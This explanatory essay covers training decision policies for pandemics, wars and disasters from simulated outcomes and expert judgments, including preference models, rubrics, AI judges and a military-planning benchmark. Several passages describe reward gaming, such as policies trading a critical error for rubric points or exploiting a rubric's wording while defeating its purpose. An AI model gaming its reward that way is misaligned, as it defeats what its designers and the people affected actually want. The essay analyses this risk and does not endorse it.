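# Reinforcement learning from expert judgment where real outcomes almost never occur

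## Why some decisions have no outcomes to learn from

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical grade, and adjusts itself to earn higher grades. The method works best where trials are easy to run and nobody disputes the grade, as in chess or a video game. Neither condition holds for a government's decisions about how to fight a major war, contain a new pandemic or evacuate a coastline. Such decisions are so rare that a system cannot learn from their real outcomes. One alternative is to let the system act in simulated crises and have experts grade its decisions.

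### A simulated epidemic

Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies*, trained a system to act as the government of a simulated town with 1,000 inhabitants and hospital room for ten critical patients. At the end of each simulated day, the system receives test results and hospital numbers, then raises, lowers or keeps the level of restrictions, on a scale from stage 0 (none) to stage 4 (the strictest). Its *policy* is the rule that turns this information into a choice. The *simulator* is the program that computes the consequences, including who meets whom, who falls ill and who needs a bed. In other fields, a mathematical model or a refereed game produces the consequences of an action.

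The *reward* is the number that training tries to make as large as possible. Here it has two main parts, both of them penalties:

reward = −0.4 × (critical patients above capacity ÷ capacity) − 0.1 × (stage ÷ 4)^1.5

A further small penalty discourages frequent changes of stage. The formula does not include deaths. Fifteen critical patients in the ten-bed hospital add a penalty of 0.2, and a day at the strictest stage adds 0.1. A day of full restrictions is therefore scored as badly as a day with the hospital a quarter over capacity. This equivalence is not based on measurement. Kompella and colleagues call their scale for the stages arbitrary and expect policymakers to substitute real economic costs.

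Training ran for about a million steps, each representing one simulated day. Each episode lasted 120 days, so the policy trained on more than 8,000 simulated epidemics. Over 30 test runs, it did better on every measure than the best hand-written rule, which locks the town down at ten infections and reopens it gradually. No real community had adopted the policy when the paper came out.

*Ground truth* means a real result that shows whether a judgment was right or wrong. Kompella and colleagues use the phrase more loosely, for the simulator's complete record of who is infected. The system playing the government sees only part of that record, and sees it late. The record is exact, but it describes only the simulation, so even eight thousand simulated epidemics provide no ground truth about a real one.

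### Rare, late and disputed outcomes

People who say that a decision has no ground truth may mean that real outcomes are rare, that they arrive too late to help, or that experts might disagree about the right decision even if they knew the outcome.

Large wars are rare, so they provide few outcomes to learn from. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) counts 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Only five of those that began after 1939 were large, with at least 26,625 battle deaths, an average of one every 12.8 years. In Clauset's model, a war the size of the Second World War occurs about once every 161 years. The postwar pattern would have to last roughly another century before researchers could statistically distinguish it from chance. If they cannot yet tell from the data whether large wars have become less frequent, they can hardly tell which way of fighting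 one works better.

No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, so there are no real outcomes to learn from. *Measuring Strategic Deterrence* (Ducharme, 2016) quotes a 1966 US Naval War College manual's statement that "wargaming creates its own history of artificial wars". A game about nuclear war can influence real policy even though nobody can check whether it was right. *Play to prevent* (European Leadership Network, 2025) describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 US wargame that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange and helped turn American policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation.

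Disaster planning also lacks outcomes to learn from, but only for the most extreme events, since ordinary storms and floods happen every year. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) generate "gray swans", extreme events that are plausible but missing from the short observational record. By slightly altering the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, they produced a storm with a track like that of Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower. Emergency planners can rehearse an evacuation for that storm, but no one can observe how the evacuation would have gone, because the storm never happened.

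Pandemics are rare too, and findings about how governments handled them can come too late to use. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its findings on the government's decisions of March 2020 in November 2025. In the *Module 2 Report*, its chair, Baroness Hallett, summed up the response as "too little, too late" and estimated that locking down on 23 March instead of a week earlier led to about 23,000 more deaths in England's first wave. Findings that take more than five years come too late to correct policy during the same pandemic, and the next pathogen may behave differently. RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported that the 23,000 figure came from modelling. England did not lock down on 16 March, so nobody could observe how many people would have died if it had. Even after a pandemic ends, real outcomes exist only for the options governments took, and the rest have to be simulated.

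The same pandemic shows that people can still disagree about a decision once its outcome is known. Sweden's Corona Commission (2022) knew that more than 15,000 people in Sweden had died, and that the country nonetheless had some of the lowest excess mortality in Europe over 2020 and 2021. It judged the reliance on voluntary advice "fundamentally correct", because citizens had kept more of their personal freedom than in many other countries. Hallett found that by mid-March 2020 the UK's governments had no choice left but a mandatory lockdown. Both inquiries wanted earlier action, and Hallett does not advocate lockdowns. Their disagreement is partly factual, since the commission thought the effect of lockdowns highly uncertain, but it is also about how much freedom is worth, which a death count cannot settle. In the formula for the simulated town, this would be a disagreement over the 0.4 and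 the 0.1. *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), from the US military's research agency DARPA, starts from similar disagreements among trusted commanders over combat and triage decisions.

When outcomes are rare or late, an expert who grades a decision is predicting how it would turn out if the event came, and that prediction can be wrong. If the dispute is about values, the expert is instead stating a preference, and a system trained on the grade adopts it. A single mark out of ten for a lockdown plan usually mixes prediction and preference in unknown proportions.

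### How many events a fair test would need

Suppose that rarity were the only obstacle, and that someone wanted to compare two policies on real events. One fails in 20% of them and the other in 40%, which is a large difference by any practical standard. Researchers conventionally ask for 5% significance (if the policies were equally good, the test would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time) and 80% power (if the difference is real, the test will find it 80% of the time). The usual formula, set out in *Sample Size for Comparing Two Groups*, then gives the number of events needed under each policy:

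n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7) + 0.84 × √(0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6)]² ÷ (0.4 − 0.2)² ≈ 81.1

The 0.3 is the average of the two failure rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for 5% significance and 80% power. The answer rounds up to 82. MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test* gives 83. Each event can test only one policy, so the comparison needs about 80 events per policy, or 160 in all. At one event every 50 years, that would take about 8,000 years.

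Fifty years is a reasonable round figure for the time between pandemics. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) estimates from four centuries of records that an epidemic as intense as COVID-19 now recurs about every 59 years, and one like the 1918 influenza about every 400. The conclusion doesn't depend on the failure rates either. If the worse policy failed in 80% of events, the table would require only 12 events under each policy, but the wait would still be 1,200 years. If it failed in 30%, the wait would be 29,500 years.

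A pandemic strikes some 200 countries at once, so researchers can learn a good deal about it by comparing countries with different restrictions, such as Sweden and its neighbours. But these are not 200 independent tests, because the countries all face the same pathogen, and they differ in age, housing and much else besides their restrictions. Researchers can therefore learn much less from them about the next pandemic.

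In other respects the calculation is too optimistic. It counts each event only as a success or a failure, but a government also cares how many people die. Clauset's war sizes follow a power law, a distribution in which a few very large cases make up most of the total. Taken at face value, his fitted exponent of 1.53 means that the average never converges, however many wars one counts, so a comparison of average deaths might never reach a conclusion. The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same for eight millennia, but Marani and colleagues found that the yearly number of epidemics varied ninefold within about 350 years.

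### Four substitutes for real outcomes

The simplest substitute is imitation learning, in which the system learns from recorded decisions to choose as experts did. It needs no outcomes or reward formula, but it needs records, which for rare events come mostly from exercises, and it reproduces the experts' mistakes along with their skill. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) identifies another limit. People can often recognise good behaviour that they could not demonstrate, such as the movements of a robot with many joints and no human shape. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, gives a similar reason for asking people which of two behaviours they prefer. Similarly, a health official might be unable to produce the best 120-day sequence of restrictions but still recognise a foolish one.

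A score computed by the simulator, as in the simulated town, avoids this difficulty because it costs almost nothing per trial and isn't affected by fatigue. *On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Epidemic Control, with application to COVID-19* (Iannucci, Barmpounakis and colleagues, 2025) made this approach more realistic by fitting an epidemic model to English intensive-care data. Over 300 days, both learned policies put far less load on intensive care in the model than the government's actual strategy had. Because the learned policies' results are simulated, the comparison is only as good as the model's account of what would have happened. Somebody also has to choose what the score measures. *Domain-driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which compared eight algorithm choices in one simulated small community, reports that epidemiology has no well-established metrics for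 this and that reward totals are a poor basis for comparison.

Where nobody can write a formula for the reward, experts can assess simulated decisions instead. Christiano and colleagues established the basic method, though with contractors who had no expertise. The contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a system playing Atari games or moving a simulated robot, and picked the better clip in three to five seconds. A second model learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of this feedback was enough to learn most of the tasks, and a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of it. The method has since spread well beyond games. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) surveys work in which rubrics, lists of separate requirements that an answer has to meet, make reinforcement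 learning possible where no checkable answer exists.

A backflip is easy to judge, though, because the contractor sees all of it. An expert judging a plan for containing an epidemic sees only the plan and whatever the simulator shows next, and has to infer the rest from a theory of how epidemics develop. The 2017 results show that a system can learn from human judgments, but not whether those judgments are any good when most of what is being judged hasn't happened yet.

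Of the four substitutes, only the outcomes of smaller events contain ground truth. Weather forecasting offers the clearest test of how well learning from them carries over to larger events, since its models learn mostly from ordinary days. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared such models with the leading European physics-based forecast on tropical cyclones. The best model, FGN, gave better location forecasts for about 90% of the 41 storms scored from 2025, but it underestimated peak winds. Part of that error may come from the training data, because the models trained on a reconstruction of past weather that also underestimates cyclone winds.

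It is less clear whether a model can extrapolate beyond the largest event in its training data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) cites an experiment in which an AI weather model, trained without the strongest cyclones, could not forecast Category 5 storms. However, the paper's own rainstorm generator produced storms longer and more intense than any in its training set. All these systems predict weather rather than make decisions such as whom to evacuate. Extrapolating from small events to large ones is probably harder for decisions, because a large event can exhaust the hospitals, roads or allies that made a policy work in small ones. Wars of very different sizes fit one power law, but this doesn't show that a policy that works in small wars will work in large ones, because the law describes only how many people die, not what would have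 saved them.

### The training loop

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes the usual loop for learning from human judgments as four repeating phases: collecting behaviour, asking for preferences, inferring a reward, and improving the policy. For rare decisions, it helps to show the scenario and its simulated consequence as separate steps, because both can be wrong in ways that an Atari game cannot.

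1. **Scenario.** Designers write or generate a crisis. If they leave out the kind of crisis that eventually comes, no later step puts it back.
2. **Action.** The policy chooses from the options its designers allowed, on information that may be late or false. The system that governed the simulated town had five stages and no way to close a border.
3. **Simulated consequence.** A program, or in a wargame a referee, works out what happens next. A systematic difference between these consequences and real ones is *simulator bias*.
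4. **Expert assessment.** Experts grade the decision. They can misjudge it, contradict their own earlier grades, or disagree with one another.
5. **Reward.** The grades become a number, often through a *reward model*, a second model trained to predict how experts would score behaviour they have not seen. The number is a *proxy reward*. It stands in for the *true reward*, what the designers actually want, which in these fields nobody can observe. The reward model may predict badly for decisions unlike the ones that experts graded.
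6. **Updated policy.** The training algorithm changes the policy so that it earns more of the proxy reward, and the next scenario begins. A mistake in an earlier step that happens to raise the reward works just as well for this purpose as a good decision.

An error in one step can also cause errors in the next. Suppose the simulator makes a disease spread too slowly. A late lockdown then appears to turn out well, so a competent and honest expert, correctly judging what the simulator showed, approves of it, and the policy learns to wait. Designers can prevent this by asking experts to grade the decision before they see its simulated consequence, but the grade then depends entirely on the expert's own forecast.

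## How expert assessments are turned into a reward

A training algorithm needs a number for every decision it tries, and it may try millions. Experts on war or pandemics have time for perhaps a few hundred judgments. The format of their judgments determines how much information each one provides and how much the expert has to predict. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sorts such feedback along nine dimensions, but four formats matter most for rare crises: a choice between two simulated courses of events, a rating, a verdict on a single step, and a rubric.

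### Choosing between two courses of events

Suppose a health official watches two simulated epidemics and says that the first went better. To turn such choices into numbers, most researchers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 and that, according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), Christiano and colleagues brought into reinforcement learning from human feedback. It assumes that each course of events has a hidden score R, and that people choose the higher score more reliably as the gap widens:

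P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) ÷ [exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)] = 1 ÷ [1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B))]

For a 120-day epidemic, R is the sum of the daily rewards. If A and B have the same R, the formula predicts an even split. It predicts that people prefer A 73% of the time if A's R is higher by 1 and 88% of the time if it is higher by 2. The prediction depends only on this difference, so adding 10 to both scores doesn't change it. The formula can therefore rank two lockdown plans without showing whether either is acceptable.

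A reward model learns these scores from the experts' recorded choices. It starts with arbitrary scores, and training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising this loss:

loss = −Σ log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

The sum runs over all the comparisons. A comparison adds 0.31 to the loss if the model scores the chosen epidemic 1 higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 lower. The policy then trains on the fitted model's scores in place of the unknown human reward, as *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) describes. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons.

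A reward model can be trained on a modest number of comparisons. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) fitted a small one to 1,130 human choices between plans for undoing damage that an AI agent had caused on a computer. A panel of 20 experts could make that many comparisons in a few days, but so few might not cover the variety of situations that arise in a war or a pandemic.

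The formula estimates how much better one plan is from how consistently experts choose it. If 73 of 100 experts prefer plan A to plan B, the fitted gap between the plans' scores is about 1. If all 100 prefer A because it is slightly cheaper, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, even though nobody thinks A is much better. If the experts split evenly because half of them object to lockdowns on principle, the two plans get the same score, just as they would if every expert found them equally good.

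### Ratings and verdicts on single steps

When an expert rates one plan 3 out of 10 and another 8, the ratings show how much better the expert thinks the second plan is. The simplest way to use such ratings is to rescale them to run from 0 to 1 and treat them as the reward. However, two experts who think equally well of a plan may rate it differently, one giving it a 6 and the other an 8.

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports an experiment in which people rated whole runs of a simulated system. The researchers fitted five reward models to each participant's ratings and trained a separate policy on each model. Participants often gave different ratings to runs with nearly equal simulator scores. The researchers interpret this as a sign that people notice things the score leaves out. The differences could also be noise, and in a field without ground truth nobody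 could tell the two apart. The paper also cites a review of algorithms published between 2012 and 2024 for learning from preferences, which found that fewer than half had been tested with people other than their authors.

An expert who compares or rates a whole epidemic sees how it turned out in the simulator, so simulated luck affects the verdict. The training algorithm must also work out which of 120 daily decisions deserved the credit. An expert can avoid both problems by approving or rejecting each decision as the policy makes it, before the simulator shows the consequences. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on an algorithm of this kind called Advise. A trainer marks actions "right" or "wrong", and the algorithm keeps a running count Δ, the number of "right" marks minus the number of "wrong" ones, for each action in each situation. If C is the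 probability that the trainer's mark is correct, then

P(action is right) = C^Δ ÷ [C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ]

If a trainer is correct 80% of the time, an action with one net approval is 80% likely to be right, and an action with two is 94% likely. Advise uses these probabilities to change the policy's choices directly, without converting them into a reward.

The method suits small games better than crises because it needs the same situation to recur and a value for C, how often the trainer is correct. Researchers can measure C in a game, but not for an adviser on nuclear escalation. If C is actually 0.5, the trainer's approvals provide no information, however many there are.

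### Rubrics and a test on military planning

With a rubric, the expert sets the requirements before seeing any plan. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed example in crisis planning. It tests mission analysis, the first step in joint planning by the US armed forces. In this step, a staff reads its orders and intelligence and defines the problem before anyone proposes a solution.

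Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises with real countries and geography. In one, the United States intervenes to protect Cuban civilians without a UN mandate. Each crisis comes as a packet of ten to twelve documents, some deliberately incomplete or inconsistent with one another. The system under test reads the packet and writes a brief of up to 3,000 words. The experts also wrote 1,257 yes-or-no items for marking the briefs, between 74 and 170 for each crisis. Most items are requirements, but some describe a specific mistake, such as presenting a moderately confident intelligence assessment as a confirmed fact.

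| Kind of item | Weight | Number of items |
|---|---|---|
| Critically important requirement | +9 | 484 |
| Important requirement | +5 | 536 |
| Slightly important requirement | +2 | 80 |
| Mistake | −5 | 82 |
| Critical mistake | −9 | 75 |

The score combines them:

score = (weights of requirements met − weights of mistakes made, ignoring the minus signs) ÷ (total weight of all requirements)

For example, if a rubric has three requirements weighted 9, 5 and 2, a plan that meets all three and makes no mistakes scores 1. A plan that meets only the requirements weighted 9 and 2 scores 11 ÷ 16, or about 0.69, and a mistake weighted −5 lowers that to (11 − 5) ÷ 16 = 0.375. A plan with enough mistakes scores below zero.

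Like the penalties in the simulated town, the weights reflect a judgment about which strengths can make up for which mistakes. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues describe a critical mistake as one that partial credit must not offset, but in a weighted sum, meeting one more critically important requirement offsets it exactly. The requirements for a typical crisis carry about 720 points in total, so a critical mistake lowers a brief's score by little more than 0.01. The weights barely change how models rank, but in training, a policy could learn to make a disastrous error when doing so earns a few extra points elsewhere.

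Of the twenty language models tested, the best, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right and scored 0.574, while the weakest scored 0.30. Because the test covers only ten crises, the margin of error is about 0.08 either way, so it can distinguish the strongest models from the weakest but not models ranked next to each other.

Across the sixteen models in the main comparison, briefs met 58% of the requirements stated outright in a single document, 49% of those that had to be pieced together from several documents, and 33% of those that a planner had to infer. In the Cuban crisis, one inferred requirement was to explain how protecting civilians would weaken the government's hold on power. A brief by Claude Opus 5 listed the government's vulnerabilities in one section and called for publishing evidence of the killings in another, but did not connect the two. Models did best on constraints,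 meeting 72% of the requirements, and worst on identifying what the commander would need to know for later decisions, meeting 31%. The gap is worrying for crisis work because a policy that has to act day after day depends on anticipating what comes next.

At least 60% of the failures were plain omissions. An expert comparing two fluent briefs could easily overlook something missing from both, while a rubric prompts the marker to look for it. But a rubric covers only the omissions its writers thought of, and a new kind of crisis may require something they didn't include.

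MA-Bench is used to evaluate models, not train them. It includes no briefs written by people, because a planning team would need a week or more to write each one, so nobody knows whether experienced officers would get 62% of the items right or 90%. Even a perfect score would show only that a brief made the points the experts wanted, since nobody tested the results of following it in a simulator or a real event.

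### An AI judge in place of the expert

A rubric also saves scarce expert time. The planning experts wrote their items once, and an *AI judge*, a language model that applies the rubric in place of a human expert, then marked 1,050 briefs, giving about 132,000 verdicts. Human planners marked 190 of these as a check, or about one in 700.

In the check, four planners with formal training in joint operations each marked the same 19 items on ten briefs. Agreement among them, measured by *kappa*, was 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is moderate at best for yes-or-no questions with written pass conditions. Kappa between the AI judge and the planners' majority answer was 0.54.

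The higher figure does not show that the AI judge is better than a planner, because a majority vote cancels out some individual slips and the comparison leaves out 26 items on which the planners split two against two. In a fairer comparison, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues excluded each planner in turn and used the majority of the other three as the standard. The excluded planner averaged 0.52, and the AI judge 0.46. The researchers also used these 190 items to choose the judge and the wording of its instructions, which probably raised its score a little. Two other language models with the same instructions reached only 0.43 and 0.34.

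Agreement between the judge and the majority was weakest on critical mistakes, which carry the heaviest penalties. Kappa fell to 0.21 on these items, although on only 22 verdicts. The planners' notes suggest that the wording confused people, because a "pass" on these items means that the brief made the mistake. A benchmark can still be useful if this confusion affects every model equally, but a policy trained on the same marks would be rewarded for some of its worst errors and penalized for avoiding others.

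Neither the planners nor the AI judge saw the original documents. The check therefore tests whether the judge interprets the rubric as planners do, and provides little evidence about whether the rubric rewards good planning. The paper acknowledges that testing this would require experts to read whole briefs alongside the packets and give an overall opinion.

### From marks to training

Rubric marks were first used as training rewards in fields with more data than crisis planning. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train a language model to answer medical questions. One version of their reward is the total weight of the criteria an answer meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. In another, the AI judge sees the whole rubric and gives the answer a single mark from 1 to 10.

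For each question, the policy writes 16 answers and the AI judge marks them all. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation or GRPO, then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If half the answers in a group score 0.375 and half score 0.69, their advantages are −1 and +1. They would also be −1 and +1 if the scores were 0.10 and 0.11. An answer's advantage depends on how its score compares with the others in its group, so even if all 16 evacuation plans in a group are terrible, training still reinforces the least terrible ones.

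Most versions also subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the *base policy* from which training began. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the objective as

average reward − β × (divergence of the policy from the reference policy)

A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point, which limits how far it can drift towards answers that satisfy a rubric's wording but defeat its purpose.

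Gunjal and colleagues then tested different sources of reward on 1,000 clinical conversations, for which physicians had written marking rubrics. A model trained with the physicians' rubrics scored 34.8%, about the same as one trained with rubrics that another AI had written from reference answers (35.9%). The score fell to 32.0% when that AI wrote rubrics without reference answers, and to 23.9% when the judge had no rubric and marked each answer out of ten. A model trained to imitate the expert answers scored lowest, at 20.4%.

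These results support rubrics over bare ratings, at least in medicine. They are less encouraging for crises, because an AI needed good reference answers to write rubrics as useful as the physicians', and nobody has a reference answer for the next pandemic. The same AI model also acted as judge in training and in the main tests, so some of the improvement may be specific to that judge. This probably doesn't explain all of it, because rubric training also improved results on the study's multiple-choice science questions, which had known answers, by up to 7% over bare ratings.

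Rubrics also help when a task is hard, because partial marks can distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt even when both fail. Suppose a policy succeeds in 10% of attempts and earns 1 for success and 0 for failure. In a group of eight attempts, the chance that all fail is 0.9^8, or 43%. Every reward in the group is then the same, and the algorithm learns nothing from it. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, found that rewards differed within 44% of groups under partial marks, compared with 6.5% under a pass-or-fail reward.

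Their procedure is also a realistic model for spending a small expert budget. Experts at an investment company graded about 100 examples and explained each grade. The researchers turned the explanations into four weighted criteria and checked an AI judge's marks against the experts' grades before training began. The task was rewording search queries, and the trained system retrieved the right documents up to 6% more successfully than one trained on pass-or-fail rewards. The expert-based part of the procedure would carry over to crisis planning, but the reward also included an automatic check that the search had found the answer, and that part would not carry over. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes a similar result, in which combining rubrics with checkable answers worked better than using either alone.

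### What the expert believes the system can do

An expert's choice between two plans also depends on how well they expect the plans to be carried out. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. If the car drives perfectly, the cliff road is better. If it sometimes swerves, the inland road is better, even if the expert was shown a cliff drive that went well. An expert who overestimates the car will prefer the cliff road, and training on that preference will teach a car that swerves to take it.

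The same problem arises in an epidemic. In a simulation, the best plan may be to keep a town open until the hospital is nearly full, then lock it down on the right day. An expert who expects the trained policy to miss that day, or test results to arrive late, should prefer an earlier lockdown. Two experts can therefore agree about the disease and the value of freedom but rank the plans differently because they disagree about how accurately the policy will time the lockdown in practice.

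Dandekar and colleagues replace the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula with the value an action would have if the system afterwards behaved as the labeller expects. They prove that, in a simple setting where labellers judge one step at a time and never choose at random, an error of δ in the labeller's estimate of an action's value lowers the policy's expected total reward by at most δ ÷ (1 − γ), where γ is the weight of each future step relative to the one before. If γ is 0.99, the loss can be up to 100 times the error, so long crises are more exposed to such mistakes than short ones.

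They also measured the effect on a small grid with a goal and two cliff squares, using computer-generated preferences. When the system moved at random half the time, a labeller who knew this produced a policy with an average return of −7.36, while one who assumed perfect control produced a policy with −8.45. Expecting too much randomness also lowered the return. When the system never moved at random, a labeller who expected it to do so half the time cut the return from 7.92 to 3.47. But accurate beliefs did not always give the higher return. When the system moved at random 10% of the time, assuming perfect control gave 3.11, while assuming the true rate gave only 1.47.

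To test whether people judge this way, the researchers showed volunteers pairs of videos from a driving simulator, one with faster driving and one with more cautious driving. Some volunteers had first watched the car drive well, and others had watched it crash. Those who had seen the crash chose caution more often (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video beforehand. The analysis covers 138 lay participants and only the answers they were most confident about, and the researchers did not train a policy on these answers. Experts might be harder to sway, or they might hold firmer beliefs about what AI can do.

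The proposed remedy is to show labellers representative runs of the current policy before they judge anything. For a crisis policy, those runs have to come from the simulator, so they would show how well the policy handles simulated delays and confusion, which may be milder than in a real crisis.

### How close published systems come to the full loop

Military researchers have brought doctrine and commanders' wishes into such systems in several ways, mostly without having experts score anything. In *Incorporation of Military Doctrines and Objectives into an AI Agent*, Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues (2023) trained a policy for a billion simulated steps in ReLeGSim, a simulator of battalion-level combat developed with the German army. An operator types a priority, such as attacking as fast as possible or keeping losses low, and the policy changes its behaviour to match. The designers wrote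 a separate reward for each priority, and the operator chooses among these rewards but doesn't judge the results.

In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) of the US Army Research Laboratory used GPT-4 without any further training. They gave it extracts from military doctrine and asked it for a battle plan, which a commander could then correct in plain language. In the test, the corrections were the same two instructions for every plan. The plans were scored in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II, where the score rose by 10 points for each enemy unit destroyed and fell by 10 for each friendly unit lost. The best version came within 3.4% of a human expert's average score, though COA-GPT lost more of its own units than the other methods. A commander's correction improved the current plan but did not carry over to the next one. The same researchers had earlier applied the idea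 to disasters in DisasterResponseGPT, using response guidelines in place of doctrine.

Newer military systems still rely on designers' formulas or simulated results. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a US Army prototype that trains simulated infantry squads for a particular mission. A squad earns 0.45 for each enemy soldier killed and loses 0.50 for each of its own, so ten enemy deaths balance nine friendly ones. A study with human leaders is still being planned. For air strikes, Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, trained each policy on 8,000 simulated missions. The policy with the highest reward broke a safety limit, such as the one on crew survival, in 44% of test missions. Their own method excludes plans that a separate risk model predicts will break a limit, and it kept violations within a 5% target. Such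 a rule suits mistakes that no amount of partial credit should offset better than a −9 does.

In epidemic control, experts have helped design the reward formula more than they have helped train the policy. Iannucci and colleagues set their reward after simulations and discussions with specialists, but the specialists did not then score the policy's decisions. *Empowering Epidemic Response* (2026), a review, divides the field into four problems: allocating scarce resources, balancing lives against livelihoods, combining several measures, and coordinating regions. It does not include learning the reward from expert assessments among them. For disasters, the closest example is *An Emergency Disposal Decision-making Method with Human–Machine Collaboration* (2023), in which a policy learned from a reward function in simulated emergencies. The policy performed better in small, slow emergencies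 than in large or fast ones.

A limited search of research preprints found no system for war, pandemics or disasters in which real experts demonstrably score simulated decisions and a policy learns from the scores. The search did not cover news, government documents or classified work. *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (Imanov, Yilmaz and Kulali, 2026) reports a system that comes close. According to the paper, 47 senior military strategists made 12,340 choices between pairs of strategic plans, and a reward model fitted to those choices predicted 78.4% of the ones held back for testing. Experts preferred the plans of a policy trained on that reward model to those of its predecessor 67.3% of the time. However, the strategists judged written plans, not what happened when a simulator carried them out.

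There are also reasons to doubt the paper's account. It gives the size of the training data as 2 billion tokens (fragments of words) but elsewhere reports that training processed 2.048 trillion, which would mean going through the same text about a thousand times. It also gives the same figure, 2,847, for the number of wargame transcripts and the number of historical campaign plans it collected. Until someone explains these figures or repeats the work, the paper is weak evidence that the full loop has run, let alone that it works.

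*Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation* (2025) describes a better-documented feedback loop with real experts, in a video game. Professional goalkeepers and game testers watch a simulated goalkeeper, look for situations it handles badly, and turn each one into a new training scenario for the system to practise. The experts change what the policy trains on without changing the reward, so their opinion doesn't have to be turned into a number. But a professional goalkeeper has faced thousands of real shots and seen at once where each one went, while few people who advise on pandemics have been through more than one or two.

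## How good expert judgment is when feedback is scarce

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) concluded that experience produces reliable intuition under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that certain cues go with certain outcomes, and the person must have long practice with quick, clear feedback. These conditions explain fairly precisely why a professional goalkeeper's judgment deserves trust. Kahneman and Klein had expected to disagree, because Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting professionals' errors, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options.

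Nurses in one neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could detect infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. Misleading feedback undermines expert judgment. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients on a ward would develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing his hands between patients, so he spread the infection and his predictions kept coming true. Exercises could mislead a crisis planner in the same way if their designers share the planner's assumptions.

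Experts cannot reliably tell from their own confidence whether they have real skill. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could predict how each would perform. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt certain. Giving more weight in a training loop to the experts who sound surest is therefore risky.

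### Which parts of a job get feedback

The same professional can be skilled at one task and poor at another. Weather forecasters, for example, predict temperature better than hail. The useful question about an expert is therefore which of their judgments get feedback. Applied to four crisis professions, the two conditions suggest roughly this division:

| Profession | Judgments with regular feedback | Judgments with little or none |
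|---|---|---|
| Triage medic | Whether a patient will get worse within hours | Whether treating patients in a different order would have saved more of them |
| Flood planner | How high a river rises after an ordinary storm | Whether residents will leave before a flood larger than any on record |
| Epidemiologist | How many cases next week will bring | How many deaths a restriction prevented |
| Nuclear strategist | How governments respond to sanctions or arms talks | Whether leaders would stop after a first nuclear strike |

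A training loop for rare crises mostly needs the judgments in the right-hand column. The strategist is in the worst position, because even success provides little information. Decades without an attack are equally consistent with a weapon having deterred the enemy and with the enemy never having planned to attack. Kahneman and Klein put warfare in the same category as poker, because both are uncertain but regular enough that good moves improve the odds. But poker players learn those regularities over thousands of hands, and nobody has had comparable practice at nuclear war.

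Experts are also inconsistent. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study in which 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality tests. The researcher fitted a simple formula to each clinician's diagnoses, then tested the formula and the clinician on new cases. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician, because it gave the same answer whenever the facts were the same. A reward model fitted to an expert's grades could have a similar advantage, but it would also reproduce the expert's consistent mistakes.

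### Political forecasts up to 25 years ahead

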